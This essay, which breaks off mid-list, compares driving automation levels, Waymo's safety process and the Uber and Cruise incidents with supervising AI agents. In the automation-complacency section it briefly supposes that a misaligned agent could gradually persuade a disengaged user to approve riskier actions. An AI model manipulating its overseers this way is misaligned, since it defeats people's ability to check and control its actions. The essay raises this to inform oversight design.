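# Self-driving cars, autopilots and algorithmic trading as precedents for giving AI agents more autonomy

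## Levels of autonomy, reliability and supervision

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code, sending email or making purchases. The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes doing tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's, which emphasizes the model directing its own process and use of tools. A system's autonomy is how far people allow it to act without someone approving or watching. People limit agents' autonomy partly because agents make mistakes. What happens to those limits as agents improve and make mistakes less often?

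Cars, aircraft autopilots and trading software all began under close human supervision and now operate with less of it, so they offer some evidence about giving AI agents more autonomy. Most of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from driving.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known scale. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts these levels to AI agents, using "principal" for the person or people an agent acts for.

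| Level | Cars (SAE International) | AI agents (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does all the driving | The system acts only as its principal dictates |
| 1 | The car helps with steering or speed | The system does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | The car helps with steering and speed; the person watches the road throughout | The system does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take control at any time |
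| 3 | The car drives; the person takes over when it asks | The system does most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions |
| 4 | The car drives and handles its own failures, under stated conditions | The system does every task in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere | The system does every task without oversight |

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, says in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the committee wanted a "very bright line" between levels 0 to 2 and levels 3 to 5. At levels 0 to 2 the person is driving, even if the car is steering, while at levels 3 to 5 the car is driving. Some suppliers advertise a "Level 2-Plus", but Wendling says no such level exists. She argues that a carmaker cannot say its car does all the driving except when it makes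 a mistake, because a person who has to watch for mistakes is still driving.

For supervision, the most important difference is between level 2 and level 4. At level 2 a person supervises and has to spot problems themselves, because the car may give no warning. At level 4 nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its stated conditions. Level 3 is in between, because the person may look away but must take over when prompted. Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no hard shoulder. A level 3 car can often pull over by itself, but it isn't guaranteed to manage it there, whereas a level 4 car must always be able to bring itself to a safe state.

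A car's level can also depend on what remote staff do. Suppose a driverless car has to cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked vehicle. Wendling counts the car as level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it round with a joystick. If that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance and the car is level 4.

The levels describe the role that the design gives each party, not how well the car drives. A driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. SAE's early summary sheet, *Automated driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", and adds that they imply no particular order of arrival on the market. A level 2 feature could therefore become a thousand times more reliable and remain level 2. Its level would change only when its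 maker, perhaps prompted by that reliability, declared that nobody needed to watch it and accepted any consequences for liability.

The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses SAE's definition, which is the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to work, including limits on place, weather, time of day and kinds of road or traffic. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, gives the examples of one feature that works in traffic jams on freeways and another that works in a single neighbourhood in good weather. It treats the level and domain together as the developer's promise to the public.

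Developers can also extend or restrict autonomy by changing the domain. University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises those who cannot show that a car is safe enough within its domain to restrict the domain further. A company can thus take the person out of the car early by starting somewhere easy, then expand. The level number does not show how difficult the domain is, so a shuttle on one quiet loop and a taxi in a large city can both be level 4. Alexander Amini, a researcher quoted in MIT CSAIL's *Explained*, has roughly this complaint. He thinks levels should also reflect the complexity of the environment if people mean to use them as markers of progress.

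### Scales for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale stays close to SAE's, with at least one real difference. At level 3 the driver stands by in case the car needs help, while the agent's principal supplies critical decisions as a normal part of the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user's job instead. They take one agent, one set of tools and one request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT) and vary only the user's role:

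- An **operator** plans and does most of the work, while the agent suggests search queries or completes bits of code.
- A **collaborator** shares a plan with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any moment.
- A **consultant** gives the agent preferences and expertise, but cannot take the controls.
- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
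- An **observer** can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

The approver's position is closer to that of a level 3 driver than a level 2 driver. A level 2 driver has to notice trouble, whereas the approver receives an approval prompt, a request to allow the agent's next action before it happens. Supervision therefore depends on the agent asking at the right times. Feng and colleagues list when an agent should ask as an open question, because it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential.

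Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Autonomy is what people let an agent do unsupervised, and it differs from capability, reliability and access. Capability is what an agent can do at its best, and reliability is how often it does it. Access, which Feng and colleagues call "agency", is which tools and accounts it can reach. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has little access and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more access but less autonomy.

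*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which caps the autonomy it may have. They then choose a permitted level, at or below the cap, by weighing the possible harm, who is accountable and whether people can undo the agent's actions. The procedure treats changes committed to a source-code repository as reversible, but not commands sent to a chemical process. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay in the lowest three of the five levels, where a person still starts, decides or supervises the work.

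Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent is tightly contained, well aligned and limited in what it can do. Feng and colleagues accept that when a human only observes an agent, the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Designers choose how much autonomy to give an agent, but their choice can still be predictable. Checking each action costs about the same however good the agent is, while the checks catch fewer errors as the agent improves. If one action in 100 is bad, a reviewer reads about 100 actions to find it. If one in 10,000 is bad, the reviewer reads about 10,000, and someone will question the expense.

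### Failure rates, nines and long tasks

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a million miles, a flight hour or an action. Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The unit matters because a low failure rate per action can still mean a high failure rate per task. Feng and colleagues note that simple errors can compound over many steps if no user steps in.

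In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability *p*, steps fail independently and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ, or about 0.37 for 100 steps with *p* = 0.99.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation predicts. Many notice and fix mistakes, so only the errors they fail to repair should count. Failures also cluster in hard tasks, so easy tasks succeed more often than the average rate suggests. But an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step.

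Heavier use can also offset gains in reliability. A system that fails once in 10,000 actions fails 100 times a day if it takes a million actions a day. If people respond to a tenfold improvement in reliability by using the system ten times as much, the number of failures stays the same.

### What a clean record can show

People would like to know a system's failure rate before they remove its supervisor, but for a good system the evidence is mostly a record without failures. Suppose an agent has taken *n* actions without a failure. How high could its true failure rate, *f*, still be?

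If failures are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. A rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time is hard to square with the record, so the 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that solves

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is nearly −*f*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

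In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use the rule, as some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and apply it where *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but can't rule out lower rates.

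The rule also shows how much evidence a reliability claim needs. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 actions takes 3,000 actions without a failure, and showing that it happens less than once in a million takes 3 million. To show that a car has some kind of crash less than once in 100 million miles, a company needs 300 million miles without one. (A single failure along the way raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.) Each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as much evidence, and the evidence carries over only if future use resembles past use. Strictly, the count has to restart for each new city or new version of the model.

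Most of the evidence needed to justify giving a system autonomy comes from letting it act. One way to deal with this is supervised operation, in which the system builds up a record while a person stands ready to step in. Another is to grant autonomy in stages, each requiring a stated amount of evidence. Individual users are probably less careful. After approving 50 of an agent's actions and finding nothing wrong, a user can easily stop checking, even though that record rules out only failure rates above about 6%.

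### Automation complacency

When a system rarely fails, its supervisor pays less attention to it, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mostly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, typically watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, two tasks that people do badly.

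Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without practice and an operator who has only been watching lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel. Operators also tend to be called on when something unusual is happening, which is when skill matters most. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

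If a computer is given a job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person supervising it cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This applies almost unchanged to AI agents.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how the reliability of automation affects people's ability to notice its failures. Forty people flew a simple simulator over four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it had missed. When monitoring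 was their only task, people did it very well and the difference disappeared. The study therefore suggests that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant and they have other work to do, not that good automation makes people careless in general. Both conditions apply to most people who have an agent running in another window.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) puts the general claim more strongly. It describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. It also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 45% reported more complacency when using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, while 46% believed it improved their awareness of the situation. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the simulator results, but they suggest that people judge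 their own attention badly. Google ran into the problem of inattention when it tested how well drivers kept watching its cars. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without checking them, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

If a reviewer becomes less attentive as errors become rarer, this could offset most of the benefit of a more reliable agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent errs once in 100 actions and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so ten errors get through in every 10,000 actions. The agent then improves to one error in 1,000, but the reviewer, who now almost never sees one, catches only 20%. Eight errors in every 10,000 actions still get through. Removing the reviewer would add only two more, and a manager might well decide that preventing those two isn't worth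 the cost of the reviewer's time.

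## Waymo: removing the driver

Google faced a version of this choice in 2013. Its self-driving car project, which started in 2009 and later became Waymo, had a system that could drive on highways while a person watched. Google had seen supervised highway driving as a quick way to get a product on the market, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). It gave up that plan after a trial with its own employees. Waymo now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

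### The 2013 trial

Google lent cars with the system, which it called "AutoPilot", to a handful of employees with long highway commutes. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* gives the rules, as Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, described them at the Frankfurt motor show. The employees could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert and keep their eyes on the road. Google would watch them through in-car cameras and take the car away from anyone who broke the rules. Employees still texted, put on makeup and used a laptop, and one fell asleep, in cars travelling at up to 56 mph.

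Google stopped the trial after a few weeks. Krafcik told reporters in 2017 that the results were "pretty scary", and that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. Within a couple of days of the nap, the company decided to work only on cars that never need a person to step in. That ruled out level 3 as well as level 2, since a level 3 driver, who has to take over when alerted, also needs to know what is happening.

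The trial was small, and the public account is second-hand. It comes from Krafcik, who joined in 2015 and told the story when other carmakers were selling the kind of feature that Google had dropped. Still, the result is close to what we would expect from the simulator experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues when people have reliable automation and something else to do. It also suggests that rules and cameras are weak protection, because these drivers knew that the system was unfinished and that their employer was filming them.

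Google kept supervised operation for testing, but the supervisors are safety drivers trained to take over when the car errs, and customers never have to supervise. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual order in a new place. Staff first drive the cars by hand. The cars then drive themselves with a trained operator aboard, and driverless operation starts only after a formal decision that the cars are ready.

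### Phoenix, then other cities

Waymo began carrying passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, with safety drivers in the cars. Waymo (2017) reported that by that October its cars had driven themselves 3.5 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation. In November it announced that it would run some of the cars with nobody behind the wheel. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explained the choice of city in Robohub's *Waymo deploys with no human safety driver oversight* (2017). Phoenix has wide streets in a regular grid, flat ground, little rain and relatively few pedestrians, which probably makes it one of the easiest places in the world to drive.

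Progress was then slow for three years. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, but only 5 to 10% of them (at most about 200) were driverless. By the end of that September its cars had driven themselves for over 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those miles were with no one at the wheel. (In early 2026 the fleet covered 74,000 miles about every three hours.) Waymo also opened the driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020, which mainly widened who could ride, since the cars were already operating without anyone at the wheel.

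The next steps mostly widened the service area. Waymo launched in San Francisco in 2022, in Los Angeles in 2023 and, with a limited service, in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve the territory. Waymo's letters to another state regulator (Waymo, 2024, 2025, 2026) record three expansions: parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula in January 2024, San Jose in March 2025, and areas including San Diego and Sacramento in November 2025. The last approval also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai.

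Waymo expanded to freeways late. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, reports that Waymo first offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways, and that a year later it had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. By then it was giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. It had given 10,000 a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

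Waymo removed the driver from its first cars in 2017, but most of the growth in driverless use came at least six years later. A few driverless cars in an easy suburb expose few people to a mistake, while providing half a million driverless rides a week requires much better evidence of safety, which was slow to collect.

### Why test miles could not settle the question

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe by their crash record alone. Crashes in the US killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving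 around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were about as dangerous as human drivers, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure their fatality rate to within 20%, since (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could use data on fatal crashes to demonstrate the cars' safety before putting them on sale.

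More common events require far fewer miles. The last column below applies the same formula to each human rate that Kalra and Paddock give.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

Waymo had driven 74,000 miles without a driver when it opened its driverless service, less than even the smallest of these distances. Even without a crash, those miles would have ruled out only rates above about 40 crashes per million miles, roughly 20 times the human rate in the table. The first million driverless miles, which Waymo (2023) reported two years later, included two collisions of the kind that people report to the police. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles, and the human rate is well inside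 that range. The driverless record could not have justified removing the driver, because Waymo accumulated almost all of it afterwards.

Waymo therefore relied on its supervised miles, but when a safety driver grabs the wheel, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed. Waymo simulates the moments after the takeover, including how other road users would probably have reacted, and counts the collisions that result. It also runs new software against logs of old drives. Webb and colleagues say that Waymo needs both simulation, for scale, and real driving, for credibility. They also admit that the method depends on uncertain models of human behaviour. If the simulated pedestrians are better at avoiding cars than real ones, the car will look safer than it is.

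Waymo separately tests how its software handles emergencies that a car may hardly ever meet on the road. Engineers build thousands of simulated scenarios in which somebody else does something dangerous and the car must brake or swerve immediately. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate version of its software through the scenarios for the conditions it will work in, and scores the collisions and serious injuries. Waymo compares the results with those of a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, a harder standard than the average driver.

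A low rate of minor crashes doesn't show that a car will rarely kill people, because a car that is excellent at avoiding scrapes in traffic could still have a rare fatal fault. Testing emergencies separately helps, but only with emergencies that somebody has thought of or seen. The remaining protection is to release the car gradually, so that an unforeseen fault appears while few cars are in use.

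### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published its decision process in three instalments. In 2020, Webb and colleagues described the methods, which they grouped into three layers. The hardware layer includes backup brakes and steering, the behaviour layer is the driving software, and the operations layer includes operator fatigue and incident response.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo assembles its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top-level claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo breaks this claim down by type of hazard and attaches acceptance criteria, which state what must be true for the remaining risk to count as acceptable. The paper describes the method but does not include the safety case itself.

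The criteria appeared two years later. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the likely harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
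| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver when others cause the danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
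| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios likely to injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Known bugs, each judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending it |

Several of these criteria concern the company's procedures more than the car's driving. Stranded cars are on the list because a robotaxi that stops on a fast road is a hazard even if it hits nothing. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company goes through the criteria before it releases any safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

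Three tiers of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product, approves the targets and the release.

The board can also limit a release it approves. It may exclude a difficult condition such as dense fog, phase the software in across the fleet, cap the total miles, or assign a smaller share of those miles to a less familiar city. The mileage cap limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. The company therefore grants permission in stages and decides when each stage begins.

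Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that the risks cannot currently be added up into one number, so the decision is a judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure.

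The people who sign off all work for Waymo. The certification company TÜV SÜD has audited the safety case programme, and Waymo (2025) says that the auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and found that the programme met industry guidelines. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows a sensible procedure, but the crash record is a better guide to whether that procedure gives the right answer.

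### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Both figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A count that small could be partly luck, but even nine crashes would be far below 58.

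| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how the benchmark is built. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

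A comparison between Waymo and human drivers also has to use the same unit for both. A collision between two human drivers involves two crashed vehicles, but a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's tally. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile. The national figures for 2022 were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are by Waymo's measure.

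The most questionable adjustment is for unreported crashes. American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still a large reduction. The figures for serious injuries are not corrected in this way.

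Other differences are harder to remove. The available mileage data do not show the time of day, although crashes are more frequent per mile late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in older cars with fewer safety features. Comparing Waymo with this average shows the effect of replacing typical driving, but it does not show that the car is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new vehicle.

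IIHS made its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept those that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The injury result is close to Waymo's own. IIHS still had to use mileage figures that Waymo volunteers, because the federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and it could not calculate a rate for any other company.

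Waymo's record has only just become long enough to be useful evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the national human rate. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, so even if no crash had killed anyone, the record would barely show that they match it.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles are constantly changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that an earlier version may have driven. He is right in principle, but Waymo can reply that its results have held up through many changes. It reported 90% fewer serious crashes after 127 million miles, 92% after 170 million and 94% after 220 million.

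But these are running totals, so they are slow to reflect a bad update. Waymo (2026) reported a little over 220 million miles driven by March 2026, so about 51 million of the 271 million came in the following three months. If Waymo's injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Reimer's objection is therefore stronger against using the total as evidence that the latest release is safe than against the claim that Waymo's cars have been safer so far. The total also doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways, because the benchmark excludes them.

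### Remote assistance

When a Waymo with no one in the driver's seat encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a remote worker, who might check whether a passenger has left a mess or suggest a path around an obstacle. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo says that these workers do not watch the cars continuously and cannot take over the driving. The car keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the situation itself before an answer arrives, and can reject the advice. Under the SAE standard, this counts as remote assistance, and the car remains at level 4.

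As a partial exception, specially trained staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Half of Waymo's remote workers are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The US group includes a collision response team, which deals with the police and arranges towing. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that a remote worker is on duty. A human driver averaging 25 mph would take nearly 14 hours to cover that distance. Waymo has therefore removed most of the working hours that driving requires, though it has added other jobs in depots and on the roadside.

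The staffing figures do not show how often the cars need help. If each request took one minute of a worker's time, 70 workers could answer one for about every six miles driven. The true rate may be much lower, but Waymo has not disclosed it and says only that requests per mile have fallen materially. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this number and all of them withheld it, according to the office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Reimer describes Waymo's service as "highly automated", with many people still working behind the scenes.

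The employees in the 2013 trial had to notice trouble by themselves after long uneventful stretches, while Waymo's remote workers get a specific question and answer it within seconds. This avoids much of the complacency problem, but the car has to recognise when it needs help, and the worker has to answer correctly from a video feed. Federal investigators described how a Waymo asked for help near a school bus, received wrong information from a remote worker and illegally passed the bus while its stop sign was out. The car was free to reject the advice, but a car that asks because it is unsure is poorly placed to spot a wrong answer.

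## Uber, Cruise and Waymo's freeways: permission withdrawn

Companies and regulators have also taken autonomy away from self-driving cars. Uber stopped all its road tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California in 2023 and never got it back. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides twice in 2026, but its taxis kept running on city streets.

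| | Uber, March 2018 | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A death | A serious injury, and an incomplete account of it | Repeated entries into closed freeway lanes |
| Who acted first | Uber, the next day | California, after 22 days | California, after six days |
| What stopped | All road testing | Driverless cars in California, then everywhere | Driverless cars on California's freeways, then on all freeways |
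| Way back | No set procedure | Satisfy the regulator's requirements | Show the regulator that the cars can handle closures and emergency vehicles |
| Result | Testing resumed after nine months, on a one-mile loop | GM stopped funding the robotaxis | Freeway rides still suspended at the end of November |

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself round an 11-mile test loop with one safety driver aboard. It hit and killed a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software classified her.

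| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then moving along the next lane |
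| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, at about 350 feet. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers to deal with jaywalkers, whom they met routinely.

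The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not respond for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash within its braking limits. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

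That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She had already completed the loop 73 times with the software driving, and such uneventful repetition produces automation complacency.

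Uber had made the driver's job harder. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in under a year. The software's one-second delay was partly meant to give the driver time to take over, but the software didn't sound an alert when the delay began. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

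Uber's earlier record gave little warning. Its cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded across all its test sites, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But by the rule of three, 560,000 miles without a death rules out only fatality rates above about five per million miles, roughly 500 times the human rate. The record also leaves out any crashes that the safety drivers prevented.

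Uber halted testing in every city the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's testing there. The state had never reviewed the programme, because a 2015 executive order let companies test without applying, as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct the car if necessary. Uber therefore had no approval process to go back through, and it closed its Tempe operation that May.

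Uber set its own conditions when it resumed testing in December 2018. The cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had also removed the one-second delay. Eleven months later, it was still testing only on that loop.

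### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 California let Cruise run its paid driverless service around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

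On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise braked hard but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A level 4 car normally pulls over to make itself safe after a failure, but here the manoeuvre added to the harm.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise then told officials, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Those giving the briefings decided to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. Different audiences ended up with different information:

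- The DMV said it saw only part of the video. Cruise staff said they had played all of it, and the investigators could not establish which version they had shown. A poor internet connection may also have spoiled the picture.
- The federal road safety regulator had a similar briefing, but received a full copy within hours.
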